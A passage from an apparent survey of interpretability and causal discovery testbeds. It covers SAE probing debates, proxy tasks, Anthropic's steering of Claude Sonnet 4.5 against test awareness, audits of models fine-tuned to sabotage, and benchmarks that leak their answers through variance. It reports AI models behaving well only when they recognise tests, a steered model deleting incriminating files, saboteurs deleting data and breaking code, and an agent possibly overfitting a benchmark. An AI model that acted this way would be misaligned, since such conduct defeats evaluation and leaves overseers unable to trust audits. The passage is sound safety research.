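DeepMind's researchers argued that if SAEs split activations completely into clear concepts, they should have done better in the probing experiments. Marks, whose group ran Anthropic's blind auditing game, replied that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiments test a separate claim, that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. He thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use.

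DeepMind's researchers answered that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. They would have accepted a small deficit, but a large one suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Ground-truth testbeds could help to settle this. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true features might give probes only a slight advantage, and suggest repeating their work on toy models with known features. In one respect, SynthSAEBench's results already match the downstream results, since supervised probes detected its features better than any SAE did. To test Marks's argument, someone could define a concept as a combination of several synthetic features and train a sparse probe for it on a perfect SAE. If that probe generalised no better than an ordinary one, DeepMind's results would be weak evidence about the quality of its SAEs.

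Success on a task does not prove that an explanation is correct either. Prompting was the best way to steer Gemma, but it explains nothing about Gemma's internals. The SAE's success in the auditing game is also weak evidence, since a simple text search could do part of the same work. Marks says such results should lower researchers' opinion of interpretability in general by showing that it has an advantage on fewer tasks than people thought.

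### DeepMind's argument for proxy tasks

Nanda's team set out a general version of its approach in December 2025. It recommended that researchers start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then find a proxy task, which is an objective task on current models that stands in for that goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from recognising tests, the proxy task could be to suppress this ability in a current model.

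The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make researchers more confident that they have moved closer to the goal. Reconstruction error fails this test because nobody could say what a somewhat lower error would allow researchers to do. Nanda says the team learned more from proxy tasks, which showed that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening in a model, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want.

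The team is wary of toy models, GPT-2 small and model organisms because findings about them may not generalise. It expects researchers who use them to explain particularly convincingly what their project is for. But it also regards the auditing game as a proxy task for understanding a model, so its programme can include tests with planted answers. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", by Sharkey and colleagues, is more supportive of benchmarks with known ground truth.

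Researchers may learn to do well on proxy tasks without getting any closer to the goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team recommends regularly looking for such failures and replacing any task that no longer tracks the goal. This is hard when the goal concerns future models, because nobody can yet measure progress towards it directly.

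This problem remains even when the answers are known. Anthropic developed and evaluated an AI auditor on the same auditing game, and warns that the results may be unrepresentative for that reason.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that reasoning about impact steers people away from important science. He argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The modulo-113 network gives this objection some support, because it had no practical use but inspired the search for circles in language models.

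DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should do curiosity-driven work, but thinks too many already prefer it. Nanda recommends exploring freely for a limited time, ideally two weeks, then looking for an objective task to check whether the results are true and useful. This would identify many unproductive projects, but it could also end a project like the modular addition work before anyone knew how it would be useful.

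### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nanda's main example of useful interpretability is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model when Anthropic released it in 2025. In his account, the model showed no misalignment in tests because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector that represented being tested, and DeepMind's team reports that measured misalignment then rose to about 8%.

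Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with the model, reports a more qualified result. The main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model never took the harmful action, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said it might be in a test.

The researchers then tried 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were the activations on one prompt minus those on another, for example "The following is a fictional scenario" minus "The following is a real scenario". Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. With the most effective vectors, the model took the harmful action in 8–9% of scenarios. With most of the others, the rate was 1–5% or stayed at zero.

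The 8% figure is therefore the strongest effect among many attempts, not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. With only 100 scenarios, a measured rate of 8–9% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 4% and 16%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of the scenarios without steering, which is too close to the steered result to distinguish the two.

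The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero.

SAEs contributed more to this case than Nanda suggests in presenting it as a victory for a very simple method over ambitious attempts to understand models completely. The simple vectors did work, but Anthropic also used an SAE to compare the final model with an earlier version, and found that features for fake or fictional content had become more active on the tests. Steering against one of these features was also among the most effective interventions in longer automated audits.

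Nobody knows the true reason for Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, so Anthropic looked for indirect confirmation. It steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength, and the model took no harmful actions. This makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have caused misbehaviour. But a vector could represent both being tested and behaving ethically, in which case subtracting it would cause misbehaviour directly. Anthropic considers this less likely, because the prompts and feature descriptions do not refer to ethics, but cannot rule it out. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for misbehaviour without steering.

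In another check, without steering, Anthropic ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 scenarios and looked at the runs in which it did not mention a test. Four of the features predicted slightly better than chance whether the model would misbehave. This fits the explanation that recognising tests improves behaviour, but the features accounted for very little of the variation.

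More direct evidence could come from a model whose behaviour outside tests is known. Hua has trained model organisms that act differently during evaluations. If steering made such a model behave in tests as it does elsewhere, this would show that the method works in at least one case with a known answer. Researchers would still have to assume that test awareness planted in a model resembles what Sonnet 4.5 acquired in ordinary training.

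Anthropic later repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and used SAE features to investigate cases where the model withheld concerning information. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The claim about representations is fairly easy to check, because Anthropic knows which inputs were tests and can see whether the distinction holds on new ones. However, a classifier that passes this check might be responding to the style of artificial prompts, so its success would not prove that the model represents them as tests.

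### Audits tried first on planted models

In 2025 Anthropic built three AI agents to help with audits. To find out how much its audits miss, it again used models with planted behaviours, this time to test the agents. One agent played the auditing game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning.

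The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified. In 88% of attempts, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for any worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to read many transcripts to identify them.

Anthropic then used the third agent on Claude 4, where it found, among other things, a tendency to drift into spiritual themes in long conversations. Researchers can confirm a finding like this without ground truth by reading the transcript and rerunning the conversation, but they cannot confirm that the agent found everything. Estimating its coverage on Claude 4 as seven out of ten would assume that its testbed score transfers, and Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may be unlike those of real models.

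In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They fine-tuned three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without this training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

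Bowman identified all five models correctly, and gave each of the three saboteurs a probability of more than 97%. The automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. Its notes on single transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but its summaries of thousands of transcripts left this evidence out. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

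This test is closer to a real audit than most testbeds are, because it used a recent commercial model, the usual auditing software and an experienced auditor. But it relied on transcripts, so it provides no evidence about interpretability tools. The saboteurs had not learned to hide their behaviour or to act well when they recognised a test. Treutlein and colleagues propose training saboteurs to do both, which would make a transcript-based audit harder and could show whether tools that read a model's internals add anything.

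## Simulated benchmarks that misled causal discovery

Causal discovery researchers, like interpretability researchers, test their methods on problems with planted answers. In 2021, three causal discovery researchers showed that a standard kind of test data contained an unintended clue to the answer.

### Finding causes in data

Causal discovery means working out from data which variables cause which, such as which genes regulate which others. The result is a graph, usually without loops, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The most reliable way to find these arrows is to change one variable and see which others change, but such experiments can be expensive, unethical or impossible, so many algorithms use only observational data.

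Observational data often don't determine the direction of causation. If X and Y are correlated, either could be the cause, so algorithms such as PC (1991) return a set of causal graphs that fit the data equally well.

Few real datasets come with a causal graph that researchers know to be right, so they usually test causal discovery algorithms on simulated data. They draw a random graph, give each arrow a random weight, and compute each variable as the weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. The algorithm receives only the data, and the researchers compare the graph it produces with the one they drew. SynthSAEBench works much the same way, with planted feature directions instead of arrows.

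### Sorting by variance

Suppose X has variance 1 and causes Y:

Y = 2X + noise

Suppose X causes Y = 2X + noise, and both X and the noise have variance 1. Y then has variance 2² × 1 + 1 = 5, so someone who guesses that the variable with the lower variance is the cause will get the direction right. If Y in turn causes Z = 2Y + noise, with noise of the same variance, Z has variance 4 × 5 + 1 = 21. Variance tends to grow from cause to effect because each variable's noise adds to the variance that comes from its causes.

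*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) named this pattern varsortability and defined it as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. Ties count as half. Sorting by variance gives a correct causal order when varsortability is 1 and is no better than guessing when it is 0.5. The chain from X to Z has a varsortability of 1.

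An effect can vary less than its cause. If X has a variance of 1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.5 give Y a variance of 0.75. But a common recipe for benchmarks draws weights with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, and two-thirds of these are above 1. When two variables have no other connection, a weight above 1 guarantees that the effect varies more than the cause. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in the simulations by Reisach and colleagues, and more than 0.71 in common non-linear simulations.

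In real data, variance depends on the units. Recording X in decimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 100, and sorting would then give the result that Y causes X. Using the same unit for everything doesn't solve the problem. A dart player's distance from the board affects how far the darts land from the target, and both can be measured in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

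### A trivial method that matched the leading ones

Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple algorithm, sort-and-regress, to test how useful this clue was. It sorts the variables by variance, then predicts each one from those before it, using a form of regression that drops weak links. On raw simulated data, it did about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods that use continuous optimisation to search for a graph.

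They then standardised the data, dividing each variable by its standard deviation so that all variances became 1. With no differences in variance left to sort by, sort-and-regress did no better than a random order. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise for all variables also performed far worse than on the raw data, where they had been excellent. The continuous methods did not even recover the set of graphs that observations cannot tell apart, so the unavoidable uncertainty about direction does not fully explain the drop.

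NOTEARS looks for the graph with the smallest squared prediction error, which explains much of this. For a graph with one arrow, the error is the variance of the cause plus the part of the effect's variance that the cause does not explain. In the example with X and Y, the errors are:

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 2 | 5.2 |
| X in units ten times smaller | 101 | 25 |
| Standardised data | 1.2 | 1.2 |

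The method picks the right direction on the raw data and the wrong one after the change of units, and it has no basis for choosing a direction once the data are standardised.

The clue could also make results worse. A second version of GOLEM, which allows each variable its own noise level, performed better when the data were standardised. Reisach and colleagues showed that its first optimisation step favours arrows into variables with low variance, which in these simulations is usually the wrong direction. They suspect, but have not proved, that the first steps largely determine the final graph.

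On real measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in cells, for which biologists agree on a reference graph, varsortability was only 0.57. No algorithm consistently did best, and most did about as well as a random order or an empty graph.

### Why standardising was not a full cure

Standardising removes the differences in variance but leaves the correlations unchanged. In the chain from X to Z, the correlation is 0.89 between X and Y and 0.98 between Y and Z. The second is higher because, before standardising, Y varies more than X, while the noise added at each step is the same size. Someone who knows only that the variables form a chain can therefore guess that the arrows point towards the stronger correlations. With weights between 0.5 and 2, this guess was right for 73% of standardised three-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains. With weights between 0.1 and 0.9, it was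 right only about 56% of the time for both lengths.

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to other graphs in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*. For each variable, they calculated R², the share of its variance that all the other variables together can explain. They then defined R²-sortability in the same way as varsortability, but with R² in place of variance. Rescaling the variables cannot remove the pattern because R² does not depend on units.

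R² is an imperfect guide to causal order. In the chain, it is 0.80 for X, 0.96 for Y and 0.95 for Z. Y has a higher R² than Z because both its cause and its effect help to predict it. R² rises from cause to effect on two of the three paths, so the chain's R²-sortability is two-thirds.

An algorithm could still exploit the pattern. The 2023 study simulated graphs of 20 variables, standardised the data and sorted the variables by R² instead of variance. In scale-free graphs, where a few variables have many connections, sorting by R² beat PC and another established algorithm, FGES, at all but the lowest levels of R²-sortability. In more evenly connected graphs, it beat PC and at least matched FGES only when R²-sortability was close to 1.

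Standardising can also make a simulation less realistic. In a long chain with large weights, the signal grows so much that the noise in later variables becomes negligible after rescaling. Each later variable is then almost an exact copy of the one before it, and few real systems behave this way.

A pattern like this could also exist in nature, and using it would then be legitimate. The protein data had an R²-sortability of 0.82, but sorting by R² did only about as well there as FGES and slightly worse than PC. Reisach and colleagues consider the prevalence of high R²-sortability in real data an open question.

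### DREAM5 and the networks of real organisms

The 2010 DREAM5 challenge compared methods for inferring gene networks, using both simulated and real data. Teams received measurements of gene activity and submitted ranked lists of likely regulatory links. According to *TIGRESS*, a paper on one of the competing methods, the organisers revealed only after submissions closed that one network was simulated and others came from the bacterium *E. coli* and from yeast.

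*KBoost*, a later paper that introduces a method of the same name, reports AUROC scores for six methods on these networks. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Method | Simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBoost | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| PLSNET | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| ENNET | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| GRNBoost2 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GENIE3 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| TIGRESS | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

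The scores clearly did not transfer. A method that scored 0.88 on the simulated network did little better than chance on yeast. The ranking did not transfer either. KBoost came first on the simulated network and joint last on *E. coli*, while GENIE3, which won the challenge, was in the lower half on the simulated network and second on *E. coli*. The rank correlation between those two columns is about −0.55. Six methods are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, but the result gives no sign that methods that do better on the simulated network also do better on *E. coli*.

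Some of the drop may come from incomplete answer keys. Biologists have probably not found every regulatory link in *E. coli* or yeast, so a method can lose points for predicting a link that exists. This would lower all the scores, and it could change the ranking if some methods are better at finding links that biologists have missed.

Predictions of how many genes each regulator controls transferred better than predictions of single links. *ComHub* combined the predictions of 35 methods to estimate these numbers, and its estimates had a correlation with the reference network of 0.71 for the simulated data and 0.38 for *E. coli*. The organisers also found that no single method was best on every dataset, but combining many methods' predictions gave good results on all of them.

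### Experiments on single cells

Causal discovery usually has to work without experiments, but biologists can now run them on genes. They use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of one gene in a cell and then measure the activity of the others. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani et al., 2022) built a benchmark from more than 200,000 such cells, using experiments that targeted 622 genes in one human cell line, K562, and 383 in another, RPE1.

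Nobody knows the true graph for these cells, so the benchmark tests each predicted arrow against experiments. If a method draws an arrow from gene A to gene B, the benchmark compares B's activity in cells where A was suppressed with its activity in untreated cells. A large difference counts as evidence for the arrow. A second measure is how often a method leaves out an effect that the experiments show.

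On the real cells, methods that learn from interventions did not beat those that only observe, although theory and simulated data suggest they should. GIES, which extends the observational algorithm GES to interventions, ranked below GES on both cell lines. Sort-and-regress came first of 12 methods on RPE1 and third on K562. Chevalley and colleagues conclude that variance carries information about causes in these data and that most methods don't use it. This is plausible because the measurements for all the genes are counts of the same kind of molecule, so choosing units is less of a problem.

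The scoring could also have helped sort-and-regress, which draws all its arrows towards the more variable gene. The benchmark measures the difference in B's activity in the activity's own units, so arrows into highly variable genes may score well for that reason alone. If so, the benchmark contains an unintended clue even though it is made from real data.

*The CausalBench Challenge* (Chevalley et al., 2025) reports that the winning entries in a later competition on the same benchmark clearly improved on the earlier methods. One of the top performers was Mean Difference, which ranks each pair of genes, A and B, by how much B's average activity changes when A is suppressed. The benchmark measures nearly the same thing, so the method's success is weak evidence that it finds direct causes.

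### Why researchers still simulate

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested five methods on simulated cells and added a sixth for real cells. On clean simulated data with 40 genes, DCDI, a causal method based on neural networks, performed best, followed by AVICI, which had been pretrained on many simulated systems. When the researchers added the random counting errors and missing readings that affect real measurements, both methods got much worse and Mean Difference performed best.

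Mean Difference also scored highest on real melanoma cells, where several of the causal methods were close to random. The methods also produced different graphs. On 40 well-measured genes, the two most similar graphs, both from versions of DCDI, shared only 28% of their combined links. The real-data scores mostly rely on the same kind of difference that Mean Difference calculates, but it also came first, with a low score, in a separate check against known groups of related genes.

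The noisy simulation therefore matched the real ranking more closely than the clean one did, at least on which method did best with 40 genes. With ten genes and the same kind of noise, GIES did best.

The simulation also exposed a fault in Mean Difference. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, suppressing X changes Z, so the method tends to draw a false arrow from X straight to Z. Sprengel and Velten could see that these arrows were false because they had the true graph. On real cells, the arrow from X to Z would have scored well. They recommend interpreting results on real data in light of the simulated ones. Chevalley and colleagues also consider simulation a valuable first check, but they note that researchers tend to generate data that match their own method's assumptions.

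By 2023, many papers used standardised simulated data, which Reisach and colleagues call a superficial fix. They recommend reporting R²-sortability and including their sorting algorithm as a baseline, and they published software for both. Adoption is uneven. CausalBench includes sort-and-regress. Sprengel and Velten cite the 2021 warning, but none of their six methods sorts by variance.

### The parallel with interpretability

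Sort-and-regress succeeded because the way researchers generated the data unintentionally made variance grow in a pattern that revealed the answer. A method could exploit this pattern without its designers noticing. An interpretability testbed can reveal its answer in the same way. For example, narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations on unrelated text, and a tool that depends on those traces could fail on a behaviour that arose in ordinary training.

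By-products of how a testbed is built can also make it unfairly hard. GOLEM's second version did worse on raw data because variance misled it. Similarly, InterpBench's very small gradients may have put edge attribution patching at a disadvantage.

The most direct lesson is to build a baseline that uses only the suspected by-product. If that baseline scores as well as a sophisticated tool, the testbed cannot show that the tool does anything more. Random baselines for SAEs similarly show how much of a score is achievable without learned features. For a model organism, the baseline could be a program that guesses the planted topic using only the average activation shift on unrelated text.

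R²-sortability showed that removing one known by-product is not enough. For instance, mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data may weaken the constant shift but leave other traces of the training. The causal discovery results can't show how common such leaks are in interpretability, because none of them involves a language model.

The parallel is weaker where researchers can intervene. A biologist can suppress a gene only partly and has to compare different cells, whereas a researcher with a neural network's weights can change any activation by any amount and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. The researcher also knows every connection and can record every activation, so no unmeasured cause can produce a false correlation. If a circuit-finding method relied on a quirk of InterpBench, researchers could find out by testing the circuits it proposes for a language model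 on that model.

Interventions have their own problems, such as self-repair and results that depend on the type of ablation. They also help less with hidden behaviours, because an auditor can intervene on a frontier model as often as the budget allows but has to know which change in the output to look for. A tool that found planted behaviours only through the traces of fine-tuning would find nothing in a frontier model, and the auditor could not learn from any intervention that something was missing.

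## Whether passing a testbed is necessary or sufficient

Testbeds can leak their answers or be unfairly hard, so it is unclear how much a pass or a failure proves. If passing a testbed is necessary for a method to work on frontier models, researchers can drop any method that fails, and if passing is sufficient, they can trust any method that passes.

### The argument from an easy test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a "lower-bound test". They argue that an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. SAE designs assume that features are linear directions, which is true in the benchmark but may be false in a language model. When an SAE does badly on a language model, a common defence is that the model's features may not be linear. That defence doesn't apply to SynthSAEBench, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute poor results there to the SAE designs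 and their training.

Zhong and colleagues make the same argument about *Pando*. Its planted rules depend on at most four labelled properties, so they are much simpler than most behaviours an auditor would worry about. If most white-box tools don't help even there, they are unlikely to help with a harder audit.

Both arguments assume that the testbed is easier in every way that matters to the method. Otherwise a method could fail on the testbed because of a property that language models don't have.

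### Ways in which testbeds are harder

SynthSAEBench is probably harder than a real language model in some ways. Chanin (2026) writes in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* that the benchmark's designers intentionally made it difficult for SAEs. For example, its synthetic features have an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 with their nearest neighbours. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need a billion features to have that much overlap. If Gemma has far fewer, and their directions are about as evenly spread, its features overlap less than the synthetic ones. An SAE that fails on SynthSAEBench only because of the overlap might then work on Gemma.

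A testbed can also lack structure that a method relies on. Matryoshka SAEs exploit hierarchies among features. They recovered few features in Korznikov and colleagues' testbed, where the features are independent, but did best on most of SAEBench's metrics on Gemma. Exact edge patching was worse than random on *MIB*'s InterpBench model but best on GPT-2 small. Researchers who required methods to pass these testbeds first would have discarded both.

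Some methods can't be run on artificial models. SynthSAEBench's activations don't come from text, so a language model can't work out what a latent means by reading passages that activate it. Prefilling requires a model that writes sentences, and a compiled transformer that counts the letter x doesn't write any. A tool that translates activations into English would also have little to translate in such a model. These limitations aren't evidence against using the methods on language models.

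*Pando* does use a language model, but its rules are random combinations of properties, so the ready-made SAE it tested has no latents for them. A model that acquired a bad goal in ordinary training might represent it using concepts an SAE has already learned, such as deception or reward. So the SAE's failure on random rules is weaker evidence that SAEs would fail on such a model than the simplicity of the rules suggests.

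### Why a pass is not enough

Zhong and colleagues warn that success on *Pando* does not guarantee success on harder tasks. One reason is that a testbed may leave out what makes the harder task hard, as Tracr circuits leave out backup heads. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list "unknown unknowns" among their benchmark's limitations, meaning things that happen in real networks but that nobody has thought to simulate. They also don't know what values would be realistic for the things they did simulate, such as correlations between features.

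A method can also pass by exploiting unintended clues to the answer in the test data, as sort-and-regress did in causal discovery. On a model organism, a pass may show only that an investigator named the right behaviour, not that the tool described the mechanism correctly.

Another problem is that methods can be tuned to a testbed, and AI agents have made this much easier. Chanin told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench and left it running overnight. By morning, it had raised the best F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with some suggestions from Chanin, the score reached 0.97, as high as that of the supervised probes.

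One of Claude's changes adapted LISTA, a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2010 that refines its estimate of the active features over several steps. The step size that worked on the benchmark seems to break SAEs on language models, and with smaller steps Chanin couldn't distinguish any benefit from noise. Chanin suspects that Claude had partly optimised for this particular synthetic model. A commenter on the post had used Claude agents to reach 0.989 with a different change, but did not test it on language models.

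### A pass or a failure as evidence

Few testbeds are strictly necessary or sufficient, so it is more useful to ask how much a result should change someone's confidence in a method. Call a method sound if it would give correct answers on the frontier models it is meant for. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a method is sound after it passes:

P(sound | pass) = P(pass | sound) P(sound) / P(pass)

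Suppose 30% of candidate methods are sound, and 90% of sound methods and 40% of unsound ones pass a testbed. Out of 1,000 methods, 270 sound ones and 280 unsound ones pass, so a method that passes has a 49% chance (270/550) of being sound. The other 30 sound methods and 420 unsound ones fail, so a method that fails has a 7% chance (30/450) of being sound.

The table shows how these results change with the pass rates. All the inputs are invented.

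| Sound methods that pass | Unsound methods that pass | Chance of being sound after a pass | Chance of being sound after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 49% | 7% |
| 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| 50% | 40% | 35% | 26% |

In the second row, most unsound methods also pass, perhaps because the testbed leaks its answer. A pass therefore raises the probability only from 30% to 33%. In the third row, the testbed is unfairly hard and half of the sound methods fail. A failure lowers the probability only from 30% to 26%, which is a poor reason to abandon a method.

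Passing a testbed would be strictly necessary if sound methods always passed, because any method that failed would then be unsound. It would be strictly sufficient if unsound methods never passed. The lower-bound argument is only about how often sound methods pass, so even if it is right, it gives no information about how often unsound methods pass.

Tuning raises the rate at which unsound methods pass. Suppose a team tries five versions of an unsound method, each with an independent 40% chance of passing, and reports the best one. At least one version passes 92% of the time. Sound methods given the same five attempts almost always pass, so a method with a reported pass has a 32% chance of being sound, barely above the original 30%.

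### What makes a pass worth more

A second testbed can help a lot if methods fail on it for different reasons than on the first. With the pass rates in the first row of the table, passing a second, independent testbed raises the probability from 49% to 68%. If the second testbed is so similar to the first that every method gets the same result on both, the probability stays at 49%. Two compiled transformers that share a residual-stream layout are closer to this case than a compiled transformer and a model organism are.

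Trivial baselines help show how well an unsound method can score. *Pando* includes a nearest-neighbour program, which predicts that the model will give the same answer as it did on the most similar known input. On models without explanations, the program was right 65% of the time, and GPT-5.1 was right 75% of the time without any tool. A tool that reaches 75% has therefore added nothing, even though that score is well above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

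Held-out testbeds limit the effect of tuning on a method's score. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent improve on relevance patching, and it tuned its method only on models that decided whether to buy a car. The new method raised the score for naming the right properties by 4.9 points on those models, 3.0 points on models that made other kinds of decisions, and 1.9 points on models that gave false explanations. Part of the improvement carried over to the held-out models, but the score on the tuning models overstated it. Chanin plans a similar safeguard, a set of synthetic models with varied properties.

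Researchers can also order testbeds by realism and try a method on each in turn, starting with the least realistic. If the method fails on one, they have fewer possible causes to check than if they had gone straight from a toy model to a large language model.

### Parameter decomposition on toy models

Parameter decomposition has followed this path since 2025. It looks for mechanisms in a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a cheaper method, SPD, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

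W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads its input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. Training favours pieces such that only a few are needed on any given input. To check that the others aren't needed, it ablates them by random amounts and penalises any change in the output.

One test was the network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Each column of its weight matrix matters only when the corresponding feature is present, so the correct decomposition has five pieces, one per column. SPD found all five almost exactly, while APD's were about 10% too small. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the network. This adds two pieces needed on nearly every input. SPD found all seven pieces, but APD failed.

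These toy models served as a screening test, and researchers continued with SPD rather than APD. But APD also needed too much compute to run on large models, so no language model result shows whether they were right to reject it. This is a general drawback of screening tests, since a method that fails one rarely gets the later test that could show the failure was misleading.

The correct decomposition of another toy model was less certain. The model had 50 neurons and appeared to compute 100 functions, one for each input, by sharing neurons between them. APD split the neurons' output matrix into about 100 pieces, roughly one per function, while SPD found 50 pieces that act together as a single mechanism. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had not known beforehand which answer was right. They chose SPD's, partly because it reproduced the network's computations more cleanly. The method being tested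 therefore helped determine the ground truth.

The network may not even have been doing what its designers thought. It has to compute ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, and half of its inputs are negative. Ignoring one function therefore gives an average squared error of 1/6 when that function's input is active. Computing 50 functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50 would halve the average error to 1/12. The trained network's error was lower than this, which seemed to show that it was computing more than 50 functions.

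Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the network's random embedding. It mixes the inputs slightly, which amounts to training the neurons on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M adds a little of the other inputs to each output. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat 1/12 on sparse inputs. SPD may still have decomposed the network correctly, but its success is weak evidence that it can handle neurons that compute many functions at once. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that a network trained with a different loss, which penalises large errors more heavily, probably does compute this way.

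### Parameter decomposition on language models

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier occurrence of a token and output whatever followed it. SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit. They then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing one or two of the resulting directions made the model much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on other facts. They note that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers, so most of their evidence comes from ablations.

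In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, tries random combinations of ablations and also searches for the most damaging ones. The decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token position.

Nobody knows the correct decomposition of this model, so Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well theirs reproduced the model's output. Randomly ablating the unneeded pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. Searching for damaging ablations did far more harm. The KL divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every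 such attack, which leaves no clear threshold for passing. They regard good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient.

Toy models were still useful for diagnosis at this stage. Some pieces of the language model seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. A theoretical toy model with 64 small circuits shows how this can happen. Groups of eight circuits can merge into one piece, and the penalty on the number of pieces in use does not discourage this. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on pieces that are needed too often.

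Larger models may be a bigger obstacle. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, in *Weights Read and Write Features*, using one weight matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four texts that activated one piece of the matrix and one text that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

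| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were no more coherent than chance. Cao and colleagues attribute this to VPD's reliance on the model's final output, which gives a weak training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model. ASPD instead trains on the matrix's own output. Toy models with one to three layers would have been unlikely to reveal this problem.

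A competing team made the comparison, and it changed the kind of matrix as well as the model size. VPD's developers might also have got better results by tuning it for each model. But if the result holds, success on toy models and a small language model did not predict success at 2 billion parameters, let alone at frontier scale.

The computation required is another reason to keep testing in steps. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) say that decomposing large models is computationally demanding and risky. Their version extracts only the components that process chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large component. They tried it on toy models, then on language models with four and twelve blocks. In the four-block model, extracting only the part that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, took about 7% of the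 computation of the full decomposition.

### Axioms for a valid explanation

Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that non-toy networks have true mechanisms at all. One response is to define what makes an explanation valid and test explanations directly on the network, without a known answer. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms for validity.

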